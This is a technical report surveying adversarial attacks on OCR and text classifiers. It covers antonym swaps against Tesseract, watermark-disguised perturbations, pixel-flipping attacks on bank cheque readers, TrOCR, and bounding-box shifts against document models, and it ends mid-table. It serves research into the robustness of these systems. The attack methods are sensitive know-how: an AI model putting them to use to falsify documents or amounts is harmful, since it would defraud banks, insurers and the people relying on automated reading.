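# Adversarial attacks on text recognition and language classifiers: documented cases, mechanisms and lessons

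## How machines read text, and what an adversarial input is

An adversarial input is a text or image that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model makes a mistake on it, while a person still reads it the same way. Researchers call the difference between the original and the altered version the perturbation. This report covers attacks on two kinds of system. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into a string of characters. A text classifier gives a string a label, such as "spam" or "invoice", or a score. For example, a toxicity classifier scores how abusive a text is. Companies often run OCR first and then a classifier on its output, so the classifier's input includes any OCR errors.

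Spammers used adversarial inputs before researchers had a name for them. In the early 2000s they broke up telltale words with punctuation and padded their messages with ordinary words, as *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett) documented. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first academic studies of such tricks to 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, December 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed that imperceptible changes to photographs could make image classifiers mislabel them. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

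### From page to decision

Suppose an insurer scans and automatically files a clinic's letter that contains the line "The doctor will see you on 1 May." The scanner produces a grid of numbers, each the brightness of one pixel, and every later step is a calculation on numbers.

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, set out the next steps for Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program. Layout analysis finds the blocks of text on the page and cuts them into strips, one line of text to a strip. The program scales each strip to match the images on which its recogniser, a neural network, was trained. The recogniser then produces a list of probabilities for every three pixels of width, and each list has 111 entries, one for each character it can output. A strip 900 pixels wide therefore yields 300 lists, for a sentence of 33 characters. A decoder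 looks for the most probable sequence overall, merges repeats and drops blanks, so that c, a, a, blank, t, t comes out as "cat". (A blank between the two l's keeps "will" from shrinking to "wil".)

How the program reads each character, including the "1", depends on the characters around it. This is one reason Song and Shmatikov, who later made Tesseract return words they chose, could not simply paste altered letters into a page.

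The recogniser outputs a string of character codes. A computer stores the digit 1 as the number 49, a lowercase l as 108 and a capital I as 73, even though they can look alike in print.

Tesseract's line-by-line design was current in 2018, but other designs have since appeared. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the move to vision-language models, which take an image and produce text about it. The newest of these handle layout analysis, detection and recognition in one model that reads a whole page and outputs its contents. They produce no intermediate strips or per-character lists to inspect.

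The insurer's software passes the string to a classifier. Suppose the classifier gives the letter a score of 0.94 for "appointment", and a rule sends any letter scoring above 0.9 straight to the calendar. The software then enters the date without anyone having looked at the page.

An attacker can target either stage, and spammers have tried both. Biggio and Roli recount that, from 2005, spammers moved their messages from the text into attached images, where text filters could not detect them. Filter makers responded by running OCR on the images. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the noise in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

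### What a misspelling does to the input

A language model takes tokens as input rather than letters. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Before the text reaches the classifier, a program called a tokeniser cuts the string into tokens and replaces each with its number on the list. A common word is usually a single token, but a misspelled word is usually not on the list, so the tokeniser has to split it into smaller pieces.

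*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows how tokenisers handle "doctor" when a typist misspells it as "doctro". The tokenisers below come from four well-known language models.

| Tokeniser of | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

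A reader sees the two strings as a word and a misspelling of it. A model with the GPT-4o tokeniser receives one number for one string and two unrelated numbers for the other. The numbers don't show that the strings share letters, so the model has to learn this from its training text. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "strawberry", whose variants each have their own token sequence, so a model must learn the spelling of the same word many times.

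The effect of this re-cutting on accuracy is less clear than it appears from the table. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokeniser, and gave them easy multiple-choice questions with and without errors. On average, the models lost 15% of their clean accuracy to English typos and 16% to OCR errors such as a zero for an O. The model with the Llama tokeniser, which cuts "doctro" into three pieces, lost only 8% to typos, while the one with the GPT-4o tokeniser lost 24%. The model with the ByT5 tokeniser works on single bytes, so a typo hardly changes its pieces, but it still lost 17%. The English test set was built from only forty questions, so the ranking is weak evidence. Even so, the ByT5 result suggests that re-cutting causes only part of the loss.

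*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) also finds that models generally do better when no word in the input is split into several tokens. But in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct lost only about 3% on two Chinese tests when correctly written text was split into single characters. An unusual split may therefore be fairly harmless when the spelling is correct, and a misspelling may have an additional effect. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a way to separate the two effects. It compares the typo "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg", with the correct word "young" split into "y" and "oung", so that both versions have the same number of tokens. All of these tests used general language models. A toxicity classifier built on such a model also receives its text as tokens, but the effect of misspellings on it has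 to be measured separately.

### The definition, and what "small" means

Write f for the model, x for the original input, x′ for the altered one and y for the correct output. In Song and Shmatikov's formulation x′ is adversarial if

f(x′) ≠ y, while D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

D is a measure of the distance between the two inputs, and ε is a limit that the researcher picks. Szegedy and colleagues also started from images that the model classified correctly, so that f(x) = y; otherwise an "attack" could succeed without changing the input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses essentially this definition, with a natural-looking input, a small distance and a wrong output.

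A reader must take x and x′ to say the same thing. Researchers can't write a reader's judgment into an equation, so they use a distance, D, that is meant to approximate it. How well it does so depends on what they are measuring.

The usual measures of the size of a change to an image are the largest change to any one pixel and the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The two can rank the same changes differently. On a page of a million pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, darkening every pixel by 0.01 gives 0.01 by the first measure and 10 by the second. Turning fifty white pixels black gives 1 and about 7, so it is a hundred times larger by the first measure but smaller by the second. Fifty black pixels in the right place can turn a "1" into a "7", which a reader would notice.

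Text can't be altered in such fine steps, because a letter is either changed or not. The natural measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Changing "doctor" to "doctro" is a distance of two, and few readers would stumble, while changing "now approved" to "not approved" is a distance of only one but reverses the meaning. A large edit can also be invisible to the reader. In Fawcett's spam examples, senders put long HTML comments in the middle of words. The mail program hides the comments, so the recipient sees an ordinary word, while the filter receives a string many characters longer.

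There is no exact measure of how much an edit changes a text's meaning. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" in the clinic's letter changes most of the word's characters but almost none of the meaning. Researchers who allow such replacements must ask people whether the meaning is preserved or rely on another model's estimate of similarity. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that attacks on text are difficult mainly because text is discrete and the altered version has to keep the original meaning.

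### Borderline cases

Suppose the "1" in "1 May" has a smudge at the top and an OCR program returns "7 May". The input is adversarial only if the clerks who read the page agree that the digit is a 1 and somebody made the smudge to cause the misreading. If the clerks also see a 7, the correct reading has changed, however few pixels the smudge covers, and anyone who made it on purpose has committed forgery. If the clerks are split between 1 and 7, the page is ambiguous and there is no agreed y to judge the program against.

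What readers see may also depend on how long they look. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites evidence that some images which fool neural networks also fool people who see them only briefly. A clerk who glances at a form may therefore read a smudge differently from an auditor who studies it, so researchers need to state which kind of reader they mean.

A grey watermark across a page is visible to everyone and changes thousands of pixels substantially, so it exceeds any tight limit on pixel changes, but people can still read the text beneath it. If the watermark is designed to make an OCR program misread that text, a definition that requires invisible changes would exclude it, while one based on how people read the page would include it. The second definition seems better for documents, where stamps, logos and stains are routine. Vassilev and colleagues also allow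 the change to be an object that people notice but think innocuous.

An attack differs from ordinary noise in that someone chooses the change to cause an error. Szegedy and colleagues compared random speckle with chosen changes on images of handwritten digits. The networks still classified 51% of the digits correctly when speckle made them hardly readable, but chosen changes with about one-sixteenth of the speckle's spread reduced accuracy to 0%. Those networks were tiny by today's standards, but the contrast explains why a good score on noisy scans is weak evidence that a model will withstand attacks. Attackers can choose changes without using mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues summarise a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which real attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images. A model cannot distinguish an attack from an accident by the input alone, since "doctro"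 is the same string whether a tired typist or a spammer wrote it.

A poisoning attack alters the data a model is trained on, whereas an adversarial input changes only the message and leaves the model as it was. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. After the filter trained on the attack messages, every word in the attacker's dictionary had a higher spam score, so legitimate mail that the attacker had not touched began to look like spam.

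### Goals, access and transfer

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong output t that the attacker chose beforehand, so that f(x′) = t. In the clinic's letter, getting the date misread as gibberish would be enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack might require it to be read as "7 May". Targeted attacks are harder to pull off but usually do more harm when they succeed, since people tend to notice gibberish. "Targeted" can have a different meaning in older security papers. Biggio and Roli use it for attacks aimed at particular users or samples, whatever the wrong output is.

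A white-box attacker can use the model's internals and, if the model is a neural network, calculate which way to nudge every pixel at once. A black-box attacker sees only outputs and has to work by trial and error. The difficulty depends on what the model returns. Many classifiers return a confidence score, which shows whether a change has helped, while some return only a label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically fool classifiers with fewer than a thousand queries. The OCR model that Sun and colleagues attacked returned only its transcription, so they had to compare transcriptions and use the differences to estimate which change to try next. Biggio and Roli point out that a black-box attacker still knows what the system is for and roughly what kind of data was used to build it.

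A black-box attacker can also build the input against a different model and hope that it fools the target too, which is called transfer. In the digit experiments, images that fooled one network on every attempt fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, while images made against the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither network, so the transfer was not simply due to the images being distorted. Sun and colleagues consider transfer unreliable against a model as specialised as one that reads pages.

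### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack reaches its stated goal. For a classifier, the goal is easy to check. For OCR, a common measure is the character error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the true text. If the program returns "7 May" in the clinic's sentence, it makes one error in 33 characters, a rate of 3%. Most offices would accept that rate, but this particular error would bring the patient in on the wrong day.

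A transcription can be partly wrong, so researchers have to choose how much error counts as a successful attack. Sun and colleagues used a similarity ratio, which is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two strings, and counted an untargeted attack as successful only if the ratio was 0.05 or below. None of the nine pages they completed met that threshold. It is so strict that the altered appointment, which scores 0.97, would not come close. Sun and colleagues also compared each result with the model's own transcription of the clean page, so mistakes the model made anyway were not attributed to the attack.

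The choice of denominator can change a result just as much. For example, a toxicity classifier might catch 800 of 1,000 abusive messages. After an attacker alters all 1,000, it catches 500, made up of 480 that it caught before and 20 that it had missed. Dividing all 500 misses by all 1,000 messages gives a success rate of 50%. Counting only the 800 messages that the classifier first got right, it now misses 320, which is 40%. Altıntaş and colleagues instead divide the fall in accuracy by the clean accuracy, which gives 37.5%. Their measure can be negative, and on average it was when they put invisible characters into Chinese text, because the models' scores rose slightly.

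Of the three figures, 40% is the fairest measure of what the attacker achieved, because the 50% figure includes 180 messages that would have got through unaltered.

Rates are harder to calculate from field data. In the phishing study, the researchers found 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. This rate of about 2% applies only to uncertain pages, and the sample excluded any page that fooled the detector outright.

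## Making a text recogniser return a chosen word

In 2018, Song and Shmatikov altered images of printed words so that Tesseract returned words with the opposite meaning, such as "fire" for "hire" and "sad" for "glad". A person would still read the original words. They had white-box access because Tesseract's code and trained parameters are public. They rebuilt its recogniser, calculated how each pixel affected the output, and then tested the altered images on Tesseract.

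The researchers chose a targeted attack because a valid word with a different meaning can go unnoticed where gibberish would not. They attacked version 4.00 alpha, which is long out of date, so their success rates don't describe current versions. Other researchers later used similar methods against newer recognisers.

### How the recogniser scores a string

For a typical line, Tesseract's recogniser outputs many more lists of probabilities than there are letters. The training images come with their text, but without marks showing where each letter begins and ends. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) therefore adds up the probabilities of all the ways the lists could spell the right text.

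Each such way is an alignment. It takes one character, or the blank, from each list, and it spells the string t after the decoder merges repeats and drops blanks. The probability of an alignment is the product of the probabilities it takes. The probability of t is the sum over A(t), the set of all alignments that spell it:

p(t | x) = Σ_{a ∈ A(t)} Π_i p(a_i | x)

The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, L_CTC(f(x), t) = −log p(t | x). It is near zero when the recogniser gives t a probability close to 1 for the image x, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the loss small for the correct text.

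Take an invented alphabet of two letters and an image just wide enough for two lists.

| Position | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Three alignments spell "a": a then a (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), a then blank (0.18), and blank then a (0.05). Together they give p("a") = 0.53. The same three patterns for "b" give p("b") = 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.17. The remaining 0.30 is split among "ba" (0.15), "ab" (0.12) and the empty string (0.03), so the recogniser returns "a".

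Adding up the alignments for each text can change which text is most likely. If both lists gave 0.4 to a and 0.6 to the blank, the most likely single alignment would be two blanks, at 0.36, which spells nothing. But the alignments that spell "a" would total 0.64. Tesseract therefore uses beam search, which keeps a number of promising alignments as it moves along the line, rather than just taking the top entry of each list.

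### The attacker's objective

Training changes the network to suit the images, while the attacker leaves the network alone and changes the image. Write t′ for the text the attacker wants. Song and Shmatikov searched for the altered image x′ that minimises

c · L_CTC(f(x′), t′) + ||x − x′||²

The first term is small when Tesseract reads the altered image as t′. The second is the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, so it penalises changes that a reader might see. The constant c sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for a given gain in probability. Every pixel must also stay within the range the recogniser accepts, from −1 to 1.

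Suppose the attacker in the example wants "b". The loss for "b" on the clean image is −ln 0.17, or 1.77. Some small pixel changes turn the two lists into (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Then p("b") = 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.39, while p("a") drops to 0.27 and no other string exceeds 0.16, so the recogniser returns "b". The loss for "b" falls to 0.94. With c = 20, the value they used for single words, the first term falls from about 35 to about 19, so the change lowers the total as long as the squared pixel changes add up to less than about 17.

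The attack starts from the clean image and calculates, for every pixel at once, whether lightening or darkening it would lower the objective. It then nudges the pixels accordingly and repeats both steps up to 1,000 times.

Making a text recogniser return a chosen word is harder than making an image classifier choose a wrong label, because every character in the output has to be correct. To turn "include" into "exclude", the attack has to change how the first two letters are read without affecting the other five. The same perturbation on "in" might not turn "internally" into "externally", because the neighbouring letters are different, so the attacker has to calculate a new perturbation for each line of each document.

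### Opposites, dates and names

For the main test, Song and Shmatikov took 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spellings, such as "presence" and "absence" or "ascend" and "descend", from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The words in a pair could differ by at most two edits for words of up to five letters, three for six to nine letters, and four for longer words. They rendered the words in 16 fonts (four typefaces, each in regular, bold, italic and bold italic).

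Tesseract read between 97% and 100% of the clean words correctly, depending on the font. After the attack, it read between 79% and 97% of all 120 words as the chosen antonym. Regular Courier had the lowest rate, and 14 of the 16 fonts had a rate of at least 90%. The average distortion was a distance of about 3 on the recogniser's scale, equivalent to turning slightly more than two white pixels black, but the attack spreads the change thinly over many pixels. These rates apply to words that already look alike and would probably be lower for arbitrary pairs.

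Such pairs are common in real text. In a public collection of Hillary Clinton's emails, 2,207 of 7,945 contained words from the list, about three each. To attack a page, the researchers altered only the lines with the chosen words and put those lines back into the page image.

One email invites its recipient to a dinner on Tuesday, May 19. In the altered image, Tesseract read the date as Thursday, May 21, a five-minute visit as a fifty-minute one, and the signature "Terry" as "Jerry". May 21 is a Thursday that year, and the writer says elsewhere in the email that he will be in town from May 19 to 21, so a reader of the OCR output would have no reason to suspect the new date.

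Another email, a statement on behalf of NATO, said that President Obama had decided to "increase" the number of US forces, which the OCR system read as "decrease". It also read a later "increases" as "decreases". (The paper's prose describes the swap the wrong way round, but the input and output printed beside it are clear.) The altered text is not quite coherent, because it still says that the allies will "also" make a substantial increase. Other swaps are more obviously wrong, such as "hired" for "fired" in "They carelessly fired the barn". A present-day language model might flag sentences like these, but it could not tell from the text alone that a plausible date was false.

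### From a misread word to a wrong label

If the OCR output goes to a classifier rather than a person, the false text doesn't have to make sense. Song and Shmatikov tested this with film reviews, which a classifier labelled as positive or negative.

The classifier for the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews was a logistic regression. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a review and converts the sum s into a score, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0.91 for "positive" corresponds to a sum of about 2.3. Suppose "fun" has a weight of +1 and "junk" a weight of −1.5. If the OCR program misreads "fun" as "junk", the sum falls by 2.5 to −0.2 and the score falls to 0.45, so one misread word changes the classification to negative. The classifier receives only the OCR program's text, which contains no sign that the word in the image was "fun".

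For each word in the review, the attacker first finds the dictionary word within two edits that lowers the score most. The attacker then makes these replacements in order of their effect until the classifier fails, and uses the altered review as t′ in the attack on the image. In one review, Tesseract returned "junk" for "fun", "mess" for "best" and "worst" for "world's", and turned three small words into "too". The score for "positive" fell from 0.91 to 0.07, so the swaps lowered the sum by about 4.9.

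The attacker had to replace about 30% of the words in a Rotten Tomatoes review, on average, to push the score below 0.1. For IMDB reviews, replacing 1% to 2% of the text brought the score below 0.01. The IMDB classifier was a neural network, so the two figures reflect different models as well as different texts.

The researchers then made altered images of 250 reviews from each site. On the OCR output, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 5% for Rotten Tomatoes and to 0% for IMDB. Accuracy started at 100% because the researchers used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, and that it then mislabelled when given the replacement words as text. On ordinary test reviews, the two classifiers were right 78.4% and 90.1% of the time. The experiment shows that the image attack can deliver the replacement words to the classifier, but not how often an attacker could change the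 label of a review picked at random.

The attack could succeed even when Tesseract did not return every planned word. Tesseract produced the intended text for 88.7% of the IMDB images, but the classifier got all the images wrong. A harder test used newsgroup posts on atheism, religion, graphics and space, and the attacker also chose which wrong topic the classifier should return. Tesseract produced the intended text for 84.8% of these posts, and the classifier assigned 86.3% to the chosen topic. Both tests used only texts on which the replacement words had already worked.

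OCR errors can also enter a classifier's training data. Song and Shmatikov replaced some training reviews with altered ones and retrained the sentiment model, which was then less accurate on new reviews. But the altered reviews they turned into images had 87% of their words replaced on average, so anyone who looked at the extracted text would have noticed something was wrong.

### What stopped the attack

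The altered images did not work on other OCR programs. OCRopus also uses a recurrent neural network, but it first converts every pixel to pure black or pure white, which removes almost all of the perturbation. If its threshold is halfway between the two, for example, a white pixel darkened from 255 to 235 becomes white again. The attack also failed on GOCR and on the older version of Tesseract, which cut a line into single characters and classify each one separately. An attacker who doesn't know which program will read a page is therefore unlikely to succeed with this method.

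Tesseract rejected some of the altered images, returning no text when it classed an image as too poor to read. In a test on 500 word images, the rejection rate rose with the amount of distortion, but low distortion did not guarantee acceptance. Tesseract rejected one altered image of "implicitly" at a distance of 2.34, which is less than the average distance in any of the 16 fonts. In the antonym test it rejected fewer than 1% of the images in any font, but rejections become more common when the attack needs larger changes.

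Attacks on printed text need larger changes to the image, because printing and scanning blur and rescale it and are likely to remove a faint perturbation. To make the perturbation survive, Song and Shmatikov optimised it over several scalings of the image and pushed the loss for the target word very low. They printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch. They show one success, in which Tesseract read the scanned word "superiority" as "inferiority". The altered image's distance from the clean one was 14.3, about five times the usual figure, and the noise is clearly visible. Song and Shmatikov give no success rate for printed pages and report that rejection largely defeated existing methods of making printable attacks.

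The attack therefore mainly threatened image files that go straight to a known program, such as uploaded scans, and was much less of a threat to letters that arrive by post. The false word also had to look something like the original and, in prose, fit the grammar and the surrounding argument.

### Words in photographs

Recognisers for scene text, such as shop signs and street signs, must cope with varied lettering and cluttered backgrounds. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked five of these recognisers in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, with full access to their internals. Three used CTC. The other two, RARE and TRBA, used attention, meaning they write one character at a time and, for each character, give more weight to the most relevant parts of the image.

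An attention model has no alignments to add up. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its characters, each of which depends on the image and on the characters already written:

p(t | x) = Π_i p(t_i | x, t_1, …, t_(i−1))

The attacker can adapt the CTC attack to this other kind of decoder by replacing the CTC loss with the negative logarithm of this product and keeping the penalty on distortion.

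Under targeted attacks, the CTC model CRNN read "2000" as "2020" and "cop" as "cvpr", the initials of the conference that published the paper. TRBA read "food" as "fool" and "veer" as "ieee". The targets could be longer than the original text or not be real words. Untargeted attacks on the same models gave results such as "youu" for "you" and "haahii" for "hahm", which a spelling check would catch. The attacks greatly reduced performance on seven sets of real photographs and two sets of synthetic images.

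Xu and colleagues also gave altered images to Baidu's commercial OCR engine and report that the images corrupted its predictions. This is evidence that altering an image can affect a system whose internals the attacker cannot see. But a corrupted prediction can be any wrong reading, so this alone does not show that the attacker could choose the words.

### Hiding the changes in a watermark

Faint noise is harder to hide on a white page than in a photograph because grey specks stand out. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) confined the changes to the shape of a watermark, which readers are used to ignoring. They had white-box access to a Chinese recogniser trained with CTC, which covered 5,989 characters and had 98.3% accuracy on its validation images. In each of 158 sentences from the *People's Daily*, they tried to make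 it misread one character as a similar-looking one with an opposite meaning. They then tested the same images on Tesseract without adapting the attack.

| Where the attack could change pixels | Chosen reading, attacked recogniser | Chosen reading, Tesseract | Any error, Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the image | 92.4% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Inside a watermark shape | 60.8% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
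| Inside a watermark shape, darkening only | 52.5% | 19.6% | 88.6% |
| Inside a watermark already on the page | 55.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Along the edges of the letters | 87.3% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
| Nowhere (plain watermark, no attack) | n/a | n/a | 17.1% |

Disguising the changes as a watermark reduced the attack's success on the recogniser it was made for. The watermark always sat in the centre of the image, even when the character to be changed was elsewhere. Changes along the edges of the letters, which look like poor printing, avoided this problem and did almost as well as unrestricted changes.

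The Tesseract results qualify the earlier finding that such images do not transfer. An attack made for one recogniser did make another return the chosen character, but in at most 31 of the 158 sentences. Attacks caused some error far more often. The watermark explains only a small part of this, since it caused errors in 17.1% of sentences when plain and in all of them when it contained an attack. Chen and Xu allow that Tesseract may have been unable to handle the noise, so the high figures in the last column may reflect noise more than features the two recognisers share.

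In a more realistic example, they altered an image of a driving licence so that the recogniser returned the number NAL12505717 instead of NHL12506717. They also changed several figures on a page from a Chinese company's annual report. Filtering the images first often stopped the recogniser from returning the chosen text, but some filters damaged the images so badly that the recogniser failed anyway.

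Chen, Sun and Xu (2020), in *FAWA*, chose the watermark's position by first running an unrestricted attack and finding the largest area it altered. They placed the watermark over that area, then searched again for changes within the watermark. They tested the method on Calamari, an open-source recogniser, using English text in five fonts that Calamari read perfectly when unaltered. Calamari returned the chosen text every time, whether the attack changed a single letter or a whole word.

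The watermark also made the attack easier. Black letters contrast less with grey than with white, so smaller changes were enough. On average, changing one letter took 60% less distortion (measured from the watermarked image) and 78% fewer steps than without a watermark. The target word also no longer had to resemble the original. "Tennis" became "amazon", although swapping whole words in Arial took roughly four times as much distortion as swapping a letter.

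When the researchers shifted the watermark about ten pixels to the right, so that it no longer covered the letter they wanted to change, the success rate fell to between 36% and 45% in four of the fonts and to 83% in Courier. The attack still sometimes worked, which confirms that these recognisers use a character's surroundings to read it. However, the shifted watermark needed about 18 times as much distortion.

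Plain watermarks alone reduced Calamari's accuracy from 100% to 77% in Georgia and to 6.6% in Courier, whose thin strokes are easily lost. An office that runs OCR on pages marked "confidential" may therefore see many errors without any attacker. Chen and colleagues also applied their method with the correct text as the target, and the adjusted watermarks restored accuracy to 100% in all five fonts. In 2026, researchers used the watermark disguise against models that read whole documents.

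### Changing black-and-white images

The conversion to black and white that protected OCRopus is a common first step in document processing, but it doesn't prevent attacks that use only black and white. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, developed a method called SCAR that flips whole pixels from one to the other. It is a black-box attack, but it needs the recogniser's confidence scores. Write F(x′)_y for the recogniser's confidence that the image x′ says y, the correct text. The gain from flipping pixel p is

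F(x′)_y − F(x′ with p flipped)_y

The attack flips the pixel with the largest gain and repeats this until the reading changes or it reaches a limit. SCAR flips only pixels on the border between black and white, where the change looks like a slightly rough edge, because a black speck in a white area would be easy to notice. To use fewer queries, it first tries the neighbours of the last pixel it flipped and any pixels that had a large gain in the previous round.

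Balkanski and colleagues attacked Tesseract 4.1.1 using 100 images of four-letter words, all of which the program read correctly when clean. They counted a success only if Tesseract returned a different English word, so reading "one" as "oe" did not count. This criterion is stricter than counting any error but looser than the one for a targeted attack, since the attacker did not choose the new word. Flipping a single pixel was enough for about half the words.

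An attacker has to search for that pixel. For "idle", which took five flips, changing most pixels made Tesseract more confident of the correct word. SCAR failed on some words, and the researchers suggest this is because no other English word is close enough in spelling. They also prove that some simple classifiers can withstand many flipped pixels on at least some images, so sensitivity to one pixel is a property of the recognisers they tested, not of black-and-white images in general.

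They then licensed cheque-reading software from suppliers to major US banks and tested it. A cheque gives the amount twice, in figures and in words. The software reads each with a separate model and flags the cheque if the two disagree, so the attacker has to make both models read the same false amount. The attack first lowers both models' confidence in the true amount. It then looks for a wrong amount that both models now score as plausible, and pushes each model towards it.

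The attack worked on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In one case the software read a cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both readings. Where the software was at least 50% confident of the false amount in both places, the attack flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide, and used more than 10,000 queries per cheque. The researchers had a licensed copy that returned confidence scores, whereas a customer who learns only whether a deposit went through would have much less information. They worked with image files and did not print the cheques, so their result does not show whether such small changes would survive being photographed.

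### A recogniser with a language model inside

TrOCR, a recogniser from the early 2020s, is closer in design to today's page-reading models, though it reads one line of text at a time. It cuts the image into patches, converts them into vectors and passes them to a language model, which writes the text one token at a time, based on the image and the tokens already written. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, Beerens and Higham (2023) attacked the smallest version of TrOCR, with full access to its internals, on a standard test set of 1,861 handwriting images.

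Their untargeted attacks raised the average character error rate above 1 with practically invisible changes. The rate can exceed 1 because it also counts extra characters. If a recogniser returned 40 characters for the 33-character line about the doctor's appointment, and none of them matched, the rate would be 40/33, or about 1.2. As the researchers strengthened one perturbation, TrOCR's output went from near misses ("Rhetau" for "Thetans") to words unrelated to the image but seemingly related to each other. At the greatest strength, where the noise was visible, it output part of the alphabet and then repeated the same two symbols. The intermediate stage could be the most troublesome, since a person who sees only the text may not realise that it is wrong.

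Targeted attacks succeeded much less often. For each image, the researchers picked one token at random and tried to replace it with the one TrOCR ranked tenth most likely at that position, without changing the rest of the line. The best of three methods succeeded on 25.7% of the images, and the other two on about 8.5%. An attacker who picks an easier target can do better on a given line. In the paper's opening example, TrOCR reads the handwritten line "A robot may not injure a human being" as "A robot may now injure a human being".

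The untargeted and targeted results use different measures, so they can't be compared directly. The error rate above 1 measures the average damage to a line, while 25.7% is the share of lines that came out exactly as planned. It is still plausible that targeted attacks are harder. Any wrong token helps an untargeted attack, and because each token depends on the previous ones, an early mistake may lead to others. In a targeted attack, an early mistake may spoil the rest of the line for the same reason.

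Song and Shmatikov succeeded with 79% to 97% of words against Tesseract, but they had picked pairs of printed words that looked alike. Beerens and Higham picked positions at random in lines of handwriting and took the tenth-ranked token whatever it was, so their 25.7% doesn't show that TrOCR was more secure than Tesseract. Someone who wants to falsify a document would look for easy substitutions, as Song and Shmatikov did.

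## Attacks on models that read whole documents

The recognisers in the previous section turn an image of a word or line into characters. A company that processes invoices usually wants something more specific, such as the total due, and finding it depends on where the words are on the page. For example, "1,200" is an amount of money when it appears beside "Total" but an identifier when it appears beside "Invoice number".

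In some systems, an OCR program returns each word with a bounding box (the rectangle around it), and a model such as LayoutLMv3 takes in the words, the boxes and the page image together. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen and Le, 2025) describes this design as still dominant in practice, because the boxes let an auditor trace an extracted figure back to its place on the page. Other models skip OCR and answer a question such as "What is the total?" directly from the page image. Donut (2022) and Pix2Struct (2023) are small models of this kind. Larger vision-language models such as Qwen2.5-VL answer questions about any sort of image.

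A model that writes whole sentences can guess an illegible word from the surrounding text. This helps with poor scans, but the model may also replace an odd word on the page with a more likely one. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tests for this by rendering pages with about 5% of the characters deliberately altered and treating that text as the correct transcription.

An attacker may want to degrade the output of such a system or to control it. An untargeted attack might make the model return nonsense for the total on an invoice, so that a clerk has to open the invoice and the payment is late. A targeted attack might make it return 12,000 instead of 1,200, so that the company may overpay. An attack that spoils 97% of a model's answers doesn't necessarily let the attacker choose what they say, a distinction that is easy to miss with whole pages. So far, researchers have shown that they can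 degrade much more of the output than they can control.

### Moving the boxes around the words

Nguyen and Le tested six families of models that rely on OCR on four datasets: forms (FUNSD), two sets of receipts (CORD and SROIE) and questions about documents (DocVQA). They moved the bounding boxes, altered the image, replaced characters in the text, or combined these changes.

To keep a moved box plausible, they set a minimum for its intersection over union with the original box. This ratio is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box 100 pixels wide moves 25 pixels sideways, its old and new positions share 75 pixels of width and together cover 125, so the ratio is 0.6, the loosest limit they allowed.

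The researchers moved some boxes at random and others by optimisation. A box enters the model as a few whole numbers, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, so they trained a small network to predict a word's box from the model's internal vector for that word. They then adjusted the vector to increase the model's error, used the network to predict a box from the new vector, and kept that box only if it overlapped enough with the original.

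The table shows how many points LayoutLMv3 lost when the changes applied to whole lines of text. For forms and receipts, the score is F1, which reaches 100 only if the model finds every field and adds no wrong ones. For DocVQA, the score measures how similar the model's answer is to the correct one.

| Change | FUNSD | CORD | SROIE | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes moved at random | 7.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
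| Boxes moved by optimisation | 13.3 | 4.8 | 5.6 | n/a |
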